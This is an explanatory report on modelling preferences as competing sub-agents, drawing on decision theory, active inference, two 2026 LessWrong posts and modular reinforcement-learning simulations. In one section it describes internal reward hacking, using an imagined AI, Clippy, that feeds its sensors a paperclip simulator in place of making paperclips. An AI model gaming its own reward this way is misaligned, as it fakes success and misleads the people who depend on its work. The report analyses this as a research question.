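# Preferences as competing sub-agents: how salience and confidence decide what an agent does

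## Preferences, sub-agents and salience

Theories of agency explain how a person, an animal or a program gets from what it wants and believes to what it does. Most of them assume the agent has a single, consistent set of wants. But people seem to want incompatible things, and how strongly they want them depends on where they are and what they are thinking about. One way to account for this is to treat each preference as a small agent inside the larger one, competing with the others for a place in its thinking. The idea has a long history, and two exploratory posts on the forum LessWrong gave it a new form in early 2026.

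### One agent, one utility function

In standard decision theory an agent has one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and one probability function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state the world might be in. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate it, multiply the utility of each outcome the action could have by the probability of that outcome, and add up the products:

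EU(a) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends (instrumental rationality).

Suppose Nora has a free Saturday and can either visit her mother or go hiking. The hike is good in dry weather and poor in rain. We can find her utilities using gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey (1926) and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). We give the wet hike a utility of 0 and the dry hike 1, and ask Nora what chance of dry weather would leave her indifferent between hiking and visiting. If she answers 75 per cent, the visit has a utility of 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. With a 60 per cent chance of dry weather, the hike's expected utility is only 0.6,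 so she visits her mother, but at 90 per cent she hikes.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given the wet hike 1 and the dry hike 5, the visit would have come out at 4 and every choice would have stayed the same. The arbitrary scale only becomes a problem when we compare agents, because we can't tell from their choices whether a step from 0 to 1 is as large for one as for another. The same Saturday might delight Nora and be merely the least bad option for her sister. The same problem arises if Nora herself consists of several agents, and any rule that adds their utilities needs a common scale that their choices don't provide.

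Nora's choices fit a single utility function only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added two conditions for gambles. Continuity means, roughly, that some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that if Nora prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third option.

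### Conflict, context and gaps

Nora likes being outdoors and she also wants to be a good daughter. On Saturday these preferences conflict, because one ranks the hike first and the other ranks the visit first. The standard theory can handle this conflict, since her utilities can record the balance she reaches after weighing both. Philosophers call a ranking by one consideration a partial preference and the balance a total preference. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports a proof by Steedman and Krause (1986) that no rule for combining partial preferences meets four plausible-looking conditions and also yields a complete and transitive total ranking. An agent's rankings could therefore be complete and transitive in each respect but not overall. Robert Nozick (1981) doubted that there is a fixed balance to find. He thought a person assigns weights to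 her reasons while deciding, rather than discovering weights they already had.

Her choice also varies with context. One Friday her mother telephones, and Nora visits her. Another Friday, with the same forecast, a friend sends photographs of the ridge, and Nora hikes. John Broome has an answer to such cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. If the context changes how Nora sees an option, the description of that option should include it ("visiting her mother, who has just telephoned"). Otherwise, her preference should not change. This reconciles the theory with Nora's choices, but descriptions this detailed make almost any series of choices consistent, so the theory predicts very little.

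Without some such answer, an agent's preferences can form a cycle. The same entry describes a buyer comparing three cars. Speed stands out when she compares A with B, safety when she compares B with C, and beauty when she compares C with A. She might then prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. If she will pay a little for each swap, a dealer can move her from A to B, then to C, then back to A, leaving her with the car she started with and less money. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump.

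Nora's preferences may also have gaps. In the first version of her story, she was exactly indifferent at a forecast of 75 per cent, so any better forecast would have made her choose the hike. Suppose instead that she prefers neither option at 70 per cent and still prefers neither at 75 per cent, although she would rather hike at 75 than at 70. Then she was not indifferent at 70 per cent, because if she had been, the better forecast would have made her prefer hiking. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and Luttens, van Hees and Jitendranath state it for any two options x and y and a marginally better version of x. The LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?* makes a similar point with pizza. Someone has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and none between anchovy and pepperoni, yet prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni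 would have equal utility, which contradicts that preference, so no single utility function fits. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life.

Whether a gap of this sort is real depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists define preferences by choices, and on that definition Nora's are complete, since she will do something on Saturday. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a judgement can be missing. Views also differ on what the gap is. Those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "epistemicists" hold that one option is better for Nora, or the two are equal, but she does not know which. She can then assign a probability to each possibility and maximise expected utility as before. Others hold that the matter is vague, that the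 options cannot be compared at all, or that they stand in a fourth relation, "parity", alongside better, worse and equal.

If the gap is real, a set of utility functions describes Nora's preferences better than a single one, an idea that goes back to Robert Aumann (1962). Every function in the set is consistent with the preferences Nora does have, so all of them rank the hike at 75 per cent above the hike at 70. Some rank the visit above the hike, and others rank it below. The encyclopedia suggests imagining each function as a member of a committee. This is a figure of speech, since functions don't act, and a committee can describe Nora's choices even if there isn't one in her head. Theories of sub-agents make the stronger claim that there is one.

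### Host agents, sub-agents and their weights

The *host agent* is the whole agent whose preferences are in question, such as Nora, a dog or a program. A *sub-agent* is a part of the host agent that has its own goal and acts to satisfy it. Many parts are just tools. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, the earlier of the two posts from 2026, gives an example from calculus. An agent that has to differentiate f + g may use one part of itself to differentiate f and another to differentiate g, and then add the results. These parts are tools, but one of them would become a sub-agent if it had the goal of staying in use. Getting the right answer might serve that goal. But if the host agent would like the derivative to be large, overestimating it might serve the goal better, and the part could even take over the other part's job.

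A *latent preference* is one that the host agent has but that plays no part in its current thinking. While Nora fills in her tax return, she still wants to be a good daughter, but that preference is latent. A phone call can bring it back into her thinking.

Psychologists and economists often use *salience* for a stimulus, or a feature of an option, that stands out at a given moment, such as the ringing telephone or the speed of the car. In the theory of competing preferences, *salience* means how consistently a preference comes up in the host agent's thinking. A stimulus that stands out can bring a latent preference to mind, but that alone doesn't give the preference high salience. One telephone call makes Nora think of her mother on one evening, whereas she keeps coming back to a preference with high salience whether or not there is a call. In this report, *salience* without further qualification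 means the salience of a preference.

*Confidence* is the weight a preference gets when the host agent chooses an action. A salient preference can have little weight, and one that is rarely salient can have a lot. Nora may think about doing her tax return every evening for a month and watch television instead each time, whereas her preference for staying alive hardly ever comes to mind but decides what she does when it does. What the weight measures is disputed. An epistemicist would treat it as the probability that a given ranking of the options is right. In the 2026 proposal, it is the power one preference has over its competitors. These interpretations differ in substance because only evidence should change a probability, while power can shift for reasons unrelated to evidence.

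An agent needs a *decision rule* to turn several weighted preferences into one action, and different rules can allow different actions even when the preferences are the same. Suppose Nora has a third option, which is to take her mother for a short walk in the park. Her love of the outdoors ranks the hike first, the walk second and the visit last. Her wish to be a good daughter ranks them in the opposite order. A rule that Isaac Levi proposed in 1974 permits only options that at least one member of the committee ranks first, so it permits the hike and the visit but excludes the walk. Aumann's rule permits any option unless every member prefers some particular alternative to it. No alternative ranks above the walk in both orderings, so Aumann's rule permits it. A rule that adds up weighted utilities might select the walk alone, but it needs a common scale, which the two sets of utilities lack.

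### Goals as firmly held predictions

The 2026 proposal starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience that gives a different account of what a goal is. On this theory, an agent constantly predicts what it will sense. When prediction and sensation disagree, it can revise the prediction or act on the world until the prediction comes true. A goal is a prediction that the agent holds so firmly that it changes the world to fit. For example, someone who predicts warm skin but feels cold puts on a coat instead of revising the prediction. This firmness is called *precision*, the weight that a prediction or a sensory signal carries when the agent combines it with others (in statistics, one divided by the variance). If a prediction of 20 degrees has a precision of 9 and a sensory reading of 10 degrees has a precision of 1, their weighted average is (9 × 20 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 19 degrees. The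 reading lowers the prediction by only one degree, so most of the mismatch remains for the agent to remove by acting. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* describes preferences in active inference as predictions that the agent never updates. A commenter objected that in the hierarchical version of the theory, where predictions form layers, this holds only for the deepest ones, such as those about body temperature. Layers nearer the senses update faster and work more like beliefs. Precision looks much like confidence, though it is not obvious that a statistical weight is the same thing as a sub-agent's power over its rivals.

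### Older versions and three current views

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Plato and later Bishop Butler compared conflict within a person to conflict among the citizens of a state. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) explained intelligence by the interaction of many smaller parts. *Subagents*, LessWrong's index of posts on the theme, includes Wei Dai's "master-slave model" of human preferences from 2009, Scott Alexander's expansion of that model from 2010 and a long series by Kaj Sotala that began in 2019.

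Current accounts of competing preferences fall into three groups. In the 2026 proposal, the sub-agents are rivals, each seeking power over the others inside the host agent. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, who mentored that work, also treats goals as sub-agents pursuing their own interests, but they bargain with one another and try to reach agreements that will hold. In the third account, preferences compete but are not sub-agents. They differ in strength and in what brings them to mind, and one prevails without any of them having a goal of its own or acting to win.

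## Preferences as rivals for attention

The 2026 proposal comes from two LessWrong posts by a single writer, whom Richard Ngo mentored at MATS, a research training programme. In his MATS profile, *Richard Ngo*, Ngo writes that existing frameworks for intelligent agency are poor at describing interactions between agents, such as merging or threatening one another. The writer looks for similar interactions within a single agent. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* argues that conflict between preferences protects an agent from a kind of self-deception, and *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes the form that conflict might take. Both posts are exploratory, with no formal model or data, and the writer speaks of guesses and plans to formalise the idea later. The case relies mostly on examples about two invented people, Bob and Alice.

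### Bob's two preferences

Bob sees himself as a good family member, so he cares about small symbolic acts, such as sharing with relatives and accepting their gifts and favours. His well-being plausibly depends on this self-image. In active inference terms, "I am a good family member" is a prediction that Bob keeps true, partly through his actions and partly by adjusting some of his other beliefs to fit. Bob is also a vegan, and he keeps "I don't harm animals" true in the same way.

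Both preferences are latent most of the time. Bob's attachment to his family affects him strongly when he visits his home town and hardly at all when he buys groceries. His veganism affects his groceries every day but has no bearing on much of the rest of his life. The writer compares this with body temperature, which people tend to think about only when they are too hot or too cold.

*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* suggests that a preference becomes salient at certain times, such as when something threatens its stability, but gives no rule for which events count as threats. A rule is easier to state for bodily needs. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on how brains regulate their objectives, likens the process to a PID controller, which can hold an oven at a set temperature. Such a controller responds to the size of the current error, how much error has built up and how fast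 the error is changing. Similarly, the brain would make an objective more or less salient as the body's needs change. The body can compare its temperature with a target, but it is harder to say what quantity Bob's brain would measure to detect that he is being a bad son.

Context also determines each preference's confidence. In the writer's earlier, simpler version, the host agent holds a probability distribution over candidate sets of preferences. For each action, it satisfies either one set drawn at random or a mixture of the sets weighted by probability. If the distribution stayed fixed at 60 per cent veganism and 40 per cent family, random draws would make Bob a vegan at about six meals in ten, which is not how vegans eat. In the later version, confidence depends on context in an at least somewhat predictable way, so veganism reliably outweighs family feeling in the supermarket.

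The writer still allows for randomness, however, in case a model needs it to get around Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that no fixed rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent overall ranking while also meeting a few mild-looking conditions, one of which is that no individual always gets their way. Steedman and Krause's proof about partial preferences, described in the previous section, raises the same difficulty within one person. A random draw avoids it by letting each preference get its way some of the time, without producing an overall ranking.

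At Christmas, Bob's family cooks him chicken. In the supermarket, one of his preferences was active and the other was indifferent, so the balance between them hardly mattered. Now each strongly recommends something the other rules out. The preference with more confidence, and so more power, decides what Bob eats, though the next section compares several ways to calculate the outcome.

### From processes to agents

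Nothing so far requires sub-agents. Bob's surroundings could switch processes in his head on and off, as cold weather switches on a boiler. The writer proposes sub-agents because of what happens after dinner.

Bob will feel guilty as a vegan if he eats the chicken and guilty as a son if he refuses it, even if he made the best available choice by some overall measure. The guilt keeps the losing preference salient and pushes him to satisfy it by other means. He might offset eating the chicken by donating to an animal welfare charity, or make up for refusing it by being especially warm and grateful to his family for the rest of the holiday. But the losing preference can also weaken permanently. Bob might decide that his family are disappointing anyway, since they aren't vegans, and care less about pleasing them.

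The writer adds that we could describe this as prediction error. Bob predicts that he doesn't harm animals, but then observes himself eating one. The mismatch persists until he reduces it, for example by donating, or until he holds the prediction less firmly, which amounts to demoting the preference.

On this view, a preference that becomes salient is making a "power-grab" inside its host, and preferences deal with one another in an almost political way. The writer therefore calls them sub-agents rather than processes that the surroundings switch on at random. The writer's view predicts that what Bob does on the Monday after Christmas depends partly on which preference lost at the dinner. If the surroundings alone determined which preference was active, it would depend only on where he was that day.

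However, a preference can leave a trace without being an agent. Someone who misses lunch is hungrier at dinner, but we don't usually call hunger an agent. Bob's choice of means is better evidence of agency. He could make up for the chicken by giving money, cooking a vegan meal for his family or persuading a friend to give up meat, and these have only their goal in common. Pursuing one goal by whatever means are available is a large part of what people mean by agency. But Bob is himself a capable planner who knows that one of his goals is unmet, and he could think of the donation without the help of a smaller planner inside him. The guilt argument doesn't rule this out. It also depends on guilty people compensating as Bob does, which a later section checks against the evidence.

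*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* explains sub-agents differently, using memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas, tunes and habits that people copy from one another. The writer guesses that when people are uncertain about their preferences, memes or clusters of memes are competing for their attention. The memes we find in people's minds are the ones that lasted and spread. A catchy song, for example, spreads because people tend to hum it to others. This selection produces memes that look as if they were pursuing survival and reproduction, although they have no wishes. A preference would be an agent in the same sense. It persists because something about it keeps bringing it back into its host's thinking, whether or not it does the host any good.

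The guilt argument and the meme argument give the sub-agent different goals. If the goal of Bob's veganism is to be satisfied, the donation is a success and the guilt should fade. If the goal is to hold his attention, the donation is a setback, because a satisfied preference becomes latent again. A preference that Bob could never quite satisfy would stay on his mind far longer, as a grudge does. The later post contains both ideas, since preferences struggle for salience and the loser's salience leads to its satisfaction. Anyone building a model would have to choose between them, because they have different implications for whether the donation ends the conflict.

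The writer hoped to borrow tools from the study of cultural evolution, which models how ideas spread and change in a population. That field is useful for studying how concepts come under selection pressure, but the writer found few tools in it that treat the ideas in one person's head as agents. The writer left open whether neuroscience or cognitive science has such tools.

### Why an agent would have rivals inside it

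Inner conflict is unpleasant and often wasteful, so a theory that makes it central should explain why evolution or learning hasn't removed it. The writer's explanation begins with a problem for any agent that has a goal in the outside world. The agent can't access the goal directly. It has internal states that represent things outside, and its senses connect the two, so it could change those states without changing the world. The writer calls this internal reward hacking.

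Clippy is an imaginary AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Clippy might represent this goal as "I observe that the world has as many paperclips as it ...". It could then satisfy the goal without making any paperclips, by connecting its sensors to a cheap simulator that shows it an endless stream of them. The puzzle is why agents in general don't do something similar.

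Active inference answers that evolution gave animals good *priors*, meaning predictions held in advance of the evidence. Animals that firmly predicted a full stomach went looking for food, and animals with less useful predictions died out. These predictions have to stay fixed. If they could update, an agent would gradually come to prefer whatever usually happened to it, and a freezing animal would end up preferring to freeze. The writer accepts this but doubts that it is the whole answer, because people don't have a fixed set of preferences and are often unsure what they want. The writer proposes that this uncertainty itself helps keep people from coming to prefer whatever usually happens to them.

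Suppose Alice wants to be successful but can monitor only her own sense of success. Rejection by a prestigious university would lower that sense, so she applies to a worse university that is sure to accept her. Some made-up numbers show how this choice can reduce her actual success. A place at the prestigious university is worth 10 and a place at the other is worth 4. She has a 30 per cent chance of getting into the first, and if it rejects her she can still go to the second. Applying to the prestigious university is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, compared with 4 for playing safe. But if a rejection would also lower her sense of success by 5, applying is worth only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (4 − 5) = 2.3 by that measure, which is less than the 4 she gets by playing safe.

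Now suppose that Alice has a friend who would think less of her for not trying. She feels a little guilty about this, which may push her to apply even though she expects to feel less successful if she does. She now wants both to see herself as successful and to see herself as someone her friend thinks is successful. Neither goal is the same as actually being successful, but pursuing a mixture of them makes her more successful.

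In the writer's model, Alice acts on one goal or the other at random, in proportion to how much she identifies with each. If she acts on her friend's view 40 per cent of the time, her average, using the numbers above, is 0.4 × 5.8 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.72. This is more than the 4 she gets from her first goal alone, but less than the 5.8 she would get by aiming only at success. The writer describes the mixture as a hedge in case the goal she would have put first is a bad one.

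Alice could hack both goals by applying to the safe university and telling her friend that she had tried for the other. But this is harder than deceiving only herself, and each additional rival goal would make it harder still. The protection also depends on the goals having different faults. If her friend admired people who play safe, both goals would lead Alice to choose the worse university, and there would be no conflict to protect her.

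The example also doesn't require sub-agents. Alice's goals could be two entries in a list from which she draws at random, with neither doing anything to gain influence. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* goes further and claims that parts of an agent with goals at odds with the host agent's can still help it achieve what it wants in the world. The paper acknowledges that this claim is contentious. For Alice's case to illustrate it, her wish for her friend's approval would have to work to keep itself in charge, sometimes at her expense, and still leave her better off overall. The paper gives no example of this kind.

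### Objections from readers

One reader replied that most people hack their own rewards quite a bit. The reader thought that when people don't, it is because they care about doing the real thing, a preference that seems to differ in kind from the others and to underlie them. The writer agreed that reward hacking is the default but was puzzled that people don't do it "literally to death". The reply was that they just don't want to, and that people value, for its own sake, keeping their inner measures reasonably close to what they measure.

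This is simpler than the writer's account and fits Alice well enough, since she might be ashamed to catch herself avoiding a test of her ability. But it has the original problem too. Alice can compare her inner measures with the world only through her senses and judgement, so "my measures are accurate" is another inner measure, which she could satisfy by persuading herself that the prestigious university is overrated. The reply is also partly compatible with the proposal, because a wish to do the real thing that regularly overrules the wish to feel successful looks much like a high-confidence preference that keeps defeating a rival.

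The reader mentioned in the previous section made a more damaging reply, based on hierarchical active inference. In this version, agents have fixed preferences for the states that keep them alive, but they can change their preferences about how to reach those states. Bob can't revise his preferred body temperature, but he can change his mind about what to eat. The writer accepted this, and *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* withdraws the claim that active inference has no way to update preferences. It adds that the hierarchy might be useful for describing power struggles.

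The concession weakens the argument further. Fixed preferences about warmth, food and water largely explain why people don't hack themselves to death, without any need for rival preferences, because a person absorbed in a simulated feast still gets hungry. The proposal is more useful in cases like Alice's, where nothing in her body registers the difference between a good university and a poor one.

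Another reader asked whether Alice has two utility functions and, if so, whether they must fit into one. They fit into one if the weights never change. If Alice always gives her own view 60 per cent of the weight and her friend's view 40 per cent, the weighted sum is itself a utility function, and Alice is a consistent agent who cares about two things. She is inconsistent only if the weights shift with context or if she draws at random.

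In Alice's case, the consistent version even does better. Suppose applying to the prestigious university scores 5 by her friend's standard and not applying scores 0, and that we can put these scores on the same scale as her own. Applying is then worth 0.6 × 2.3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.38, against 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for playing safe. She therefore applies every time and gets the full 5.8, where random draws gave her 4.72. So the second goal helps Alice, and the inconsistency in the title of the earlier post adds nothing here. A defence of inconsistency would have to show what else it adds. For example, an agent might find it harder to game a mixture of goals that keeps changing.

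The reader who asked the question also suggested that hard balancing problems of this sort might prevent catastrophic outcomes, because an agent that has to solve one can't pursue its only goal too aggressively. That benefit, too, would be available to an agent with fixed weights.

### Simulated agents with one module for each need

Alice can't show that agents with conflicting parts do better in general, but computer simulations by Zack Dulberg, Rachit Dubey, Isabel Berwian and Jonathan Cohen at Princeton University provide some evidence on the question. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually the program gets a single reward, so if it has several needs, the designer combines them into one number before learning starts. The alternative is to give each need its own learner and combine the learners' recommendations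 only when the program has to act.

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested the two approaches on a simple survival task. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, one centred on each corner. It has to keep four internal levels, which we can think of as water, food, salt and warmth, at 5 each. All four start at 0.5 and drop by 0.004 with every step. A level rises when the agent reaches a place with the matching resource. The agent sees only the squares immediately around it and has 30,000 steps to learn. Its needs conflict because if it settles in the water corner, its water level recovers but the other three run down.

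Both kinds of agent learn to estimate how much reward will follow from each possible move, a number called the move's Q-value. The unified agent has one network and one reward. At each step the program calculates the agent's total drive,

D = √((5 − h₁)⁴ + (5 − h₂)⁴ + (5 − h₃)⁴ + (5 − h₄)⁴)

where h₁ to h₄ are the four levels, and the reward is the amount by which D has fallen. The modular agent has four networks, each of which receives a reward for one need only. With a single need the formula reduces to the square of the gap, (5 − h)². To choose a move, the program adds up the four networks' Q-values for each direction and normally takes the direction with the highest total.

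Suppose an agent is 3 short of water and 1 short of food, with its other levels on target. Its total drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = √82, or about 9.06. If it eats enough to close the food gap, the drive falls to 9, and the unified agent receives a reward of about 0.06. In the modular agent, the food network receives a reward of 1 for the same meal. The unified agent's reward therefore barely reflects the value of food when it is this thirsty, whereas the modular agent's food network keeps learning about food however thirsty the agent is.

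The researchers took care to give the unified agent a fair chance. They first checked that it could do the task, and it reliably brought its levels close to a range of targets. They gave each agent roughly 1.09 million adjustable parameters. For both agents, they also weighted later rewards by the amount that had worked best for the unified agent.

A learner that always takes the move it currently rates highest may never find a better one, so designers usually make it move at random for a while. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from one step to 10,000 and measured how far the levels were from their targets in the second half of the run. The unified agent improved as the period grew longer. The modular agent did about equally well at every length, and with almost no random moves it matched or beat the best unified agents. The researchers hypothesize that conflict between the modules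 makes the agent explore, because when thirst determines the direction, the food network learns about places it would not have chosen.

In another test, the researchers waited until halfway through the run and then fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the unified agent's other levels were disrupted and showed no clear recovery.

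Part of this last result may come from the reward formula. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If that term stays in the sum, as the formula implies, closing a food gap of 1 reduces the drive only from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The unified agent would then have almost nothing to learn from. A plain sum of the four squared gaps would avoid this problem and give the unified agent exactly the total of the four networks' rewards. The test is therefore clearer evidence against one way of merging needs into a single measure than against single measures in general.

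The team's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), compared the two designs in various environments. The modular agents again explored without being prompted to, and they kept performing well when the environment changed and when the number of conflicting needs increased. Further analysis suggested that the last two advantages came from the exploration and from a more efficient representation of the task. The researchers suggest that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

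Later papers discuss the design as a way to model bodily needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) credits it with solving the problem of regulating several needs at once, with each network learning its own policy from its own reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the networks as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action. Both papers describe the original result without testing it again.

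The simulations support part of the 2026 proposal by showing that an agent whose parts each pursue one need can look after itself better than an agent with one overall measure of success, at least when that measure is as lopsided as the one in the 2022 paper. But all four networks contribute to every move, so the simulations don't include a contest for attention. No need is ever latent, and salience gives no network extra influence. A neglected need has more influence later only because its level has dropped, which makes it more like hunger than guilt. The agents also can't tamper with their own levels, so the simulations provide no evidence about internal reward hacking.

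Adding up Q-values also requires a common scale, which the researchers supplied by giving every need the same formula and target. They suggest that an additional learner could re-weight the needs over time. That would be closer to the context-dependent confidence of Bob's preferences, and it would also show whether shifting weights do better than fixed ones.

### What a full model must explain

Turning the proposal into a model would mean answering at least six questions.

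1. What wakes a preference? If the answer is a threat to its stability, the model has to say in advance which events are threats. The smell of roast chicken presumably wakes Bob's veganism, but it is less clear whether a leather armchair should.

2. What sets its weight? Context explains why veganism outweighs family feeling in the supermarket. At the Christmas table the context makes both preferences relevant, so something else must determine which of them weighs more.

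3. How does one act result? The host agent might draw one preference at random or satisfy a weighted mixture. Some acts don't mix, since eating half the chicken would break Bob's principles and might still offend his family.

4. Why does the loser leave a trace? A model should predict how long Bob's guilt lasts and whether a donation ends it. It should also predict when he will compensate a defeated preference and when he will demote it.

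5. How do some preferences become entrenched? The writer suggests that the dominant ones, which define an agent's fundamental make-up, are those that are often visible and carry a lot of weight. But the preference for a normal body temperature is rarely visible and is as entrenched as any. One reader saw another route, in which long-term preferences such as being productive gradually suppress short-sighted ones such as partying, an argument that a later section examines.

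6. Why does the conflict not wreck the agent? Sub-agents that seek power over one another have reason to sabotage one another. The networks in the simulations couldn't do so, because the program fixed the rule for combining their Q-values. Bob has no programmer, and a model has to explain why his veganism doesn't simply keep him away from his family at Christmas.

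## How confidence and salience produce a choice

The 2026 proposal gives no way to calculate which preferences become active, how much confidence each has, or which act results. Procedures from other fields could fill these gaps. They give definite answers when applied to Bob's Christmas dinner, but those answers sometimes differ.

### Waking a preference

A model first needs a rule for selecting which preferences take part in a decision. *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents* (Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada, 2020) proposes one for robots and virtual characters that operate among people. The basic unit is the *Cognitive Social Frame*, which links a kind of social situation to the knowledge, norms and goals the agent needs in it. For example, a man who coaches his son's football team has a coach frame and a father frame. We can treat "vegan" and "good family member" as two of Bob's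 frames, although a frame contains more than a preference.

Every frame whose salience is above a fixed threshold becomes active. Salience ranges from −1 to 1 and combines two numbers. The first is the frame's fitness, which is above 0 and at most 1, and measures how well the frame suits the present situation. The second ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much the agent leans towards the frame regardless of the situation. Salience applies to a single moment, so how consistently a preference comes up in Bob's thinking would depend on how often its frame passes the threshold.

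Rato and colleagues want a frame's salience to increase in proportion to both leaning and fitness but don't give a formula. The simplest formula is to multiply the two. Suppose Bob's leaning is 0.8 towards the vegan frame and 0.6 towards the family frame, and the threshold for a frame to be active is 0.3. In the supermarket, the vegan frame has a fitness of 0.9 and the family frame 0.1, so their saliences are 0.72 and 0.06 and only the vegan frame is active. At Christmas dinner, with fitnesses of 0.7 and 1, the saliences are 0.56 and 0.60, so both frames are active. In a budget meeting at work, where each has a fitness of 0.1, both stay latent.

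If we averaged the two numbers instead, the family frame would score 0.35 in the supermarket and become active there, and both frames would be active in the budget meeting. A threshold of 0.5 would correct these cases, but a frame with the maximum leaning of 1 would still be active everywhere, because its average is always above 0.5. That fits an obsession better than the wish to stay alive, which people hold firmly and seldom think about. Under multiplication, if Nora dislikes being a taxpayer, her leaning towards that frame is negative, and no letter from the tax office could activate it.

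In both formulas, a frame becomes active because it fits the situation, whereas the 2026 proposal suggests that a preference becomes active when something threatens its stability. The two ideas lead to different predictions for a dinner where all the food is vegan. The vegan frame fits, since the occasion is about food, but nothing threatens Bob's veganism, so under the 2026 proposal he should hardly think about it.

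In each cycle the agent perceives its surroundings, interprets them, updates its set of active frames, runs whatever those frames contain, and acts. Because interpretation comes before the update, the agent interprets its surroundings using the frames left over from the previous cycle. Each frame filters what the agent perceives and adds a social meaning to it. When the coach's son plays badly, the coach frame presents him as a liability and the father frame as a boy who deserves a chance, and both descriptions enter the agent's picture of the situation.

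A latent frame adds nothing to this picture. If only Bob's family frame is active when dessert arrives, he may see a jelly his grandmother made for him and overlook the gelatine in it, so that nothing activates his vegan frame. An active preference could thus keep a competing one latent by filtering out whatever would activate it. This would give it power over its competitor without requiring it to plan anything.

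In the basic model, frames switch on and off abruptly. Rato and colleagues also describe a variant in which the contents of an active frame fade gradually and drop out once their salience is low enough, unless the situation renews them. If the vegan frame's contents start at 0.56 and lose a fifth of their salience every hour, they stay above 0.3 for nearly three hours after dinner. But this fading applies equally to winning and losing preferences, whereas guilt keeps only the losing preference salient.

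The paper reports no working program or experiment. It also does not address Bob's difficulty, because it leaves conflicts between active frames to whatever decision-making methods the frames contain.

### Three rules for the dinner

With both preferences active, Bob can refuse the meal, eat only the side dishes, or eat the chicken. Suppose his veganism has a confidence of 0.6, his family feeling has a confidence of 0.4, and we can put their utilities on one scale.

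| What Bob does | Veganism (0.6) | Family (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the meal | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Eats only the side dishes | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Eats the chicken | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* uses random draws, under which Bob refuses 60 per cent of the time, eats the chicken 40 per cent of the time, and never eats just the side dishes. A second rule always follows the preference with the most confidence, so Bob always refuses. A third rule picks the option with the highest weighted average, shown in the last column, so Bob eats just the side dishes.

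Random draws are worse for both preferences here than the side dishes. They give his veganism an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and his family feeling 0.4 × 10 = 4, while the side dishes would give them 8 and 5 every time. A rule that uses only first choices can't select a compromise that is every preference's second choice.

Averaging is also less sensitive to the exact level of confidence. If w is the weight on veganism, refusing scores 10w, the side dishes score 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w, and the chicken scores 10 − 10w. The side dishes beat the chicken when w is above 5/13 (about 0.385) and beat refusing when w is below 5/7 (about 0.714), so Bob eats the side dishes at any weight between these values. Under the second rule his choice flips at 0.5, and under random draws every change in confidence shifts the odds a little.

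However, averaging doesn't favour an option just because it is a compromise. Eating half the chicken might be worth 1 to Bob's veganism and 6 to his family feeling. At equal weights that scores 3.5, while refusing and eating it all score 5 each. Any other weights raise one of those two scores, so Bob never eats half the chicken. If the side dishes weren't an option, averaging would make him refuse, as the second rule does.

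Averaging is flexible, but its results depend on the common scale. If we triple all the utilities for family feeling, the weighted averages become 6.0, 10.8 and 12.0, and Bob eats the chicken. The other two rules use only each preference's first choice, so their results don't change.

Under the second rule, which researchers call winner-take-all, a weaker preference can still direct behaviour later if the stronger one weakens as it is satisfied. In *Action Selection Properties in a Software Simulated Agent*, Gershenson García, González Pérez and Negrete Martínez simulated an animal that gets thirsty, hungry and tired. When it can see something to satisfy each need, the needs compete and only the winner directs its behaviour. In one test, thirst was the animal's strongest need, so it went to the water and drank, and its thirst fell. In another, it was equally hungry and thirsty. It went to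 a place where food and water lay side by side, drank until its thirst had weakened enough for hunger to win, and then ate without walking any further.

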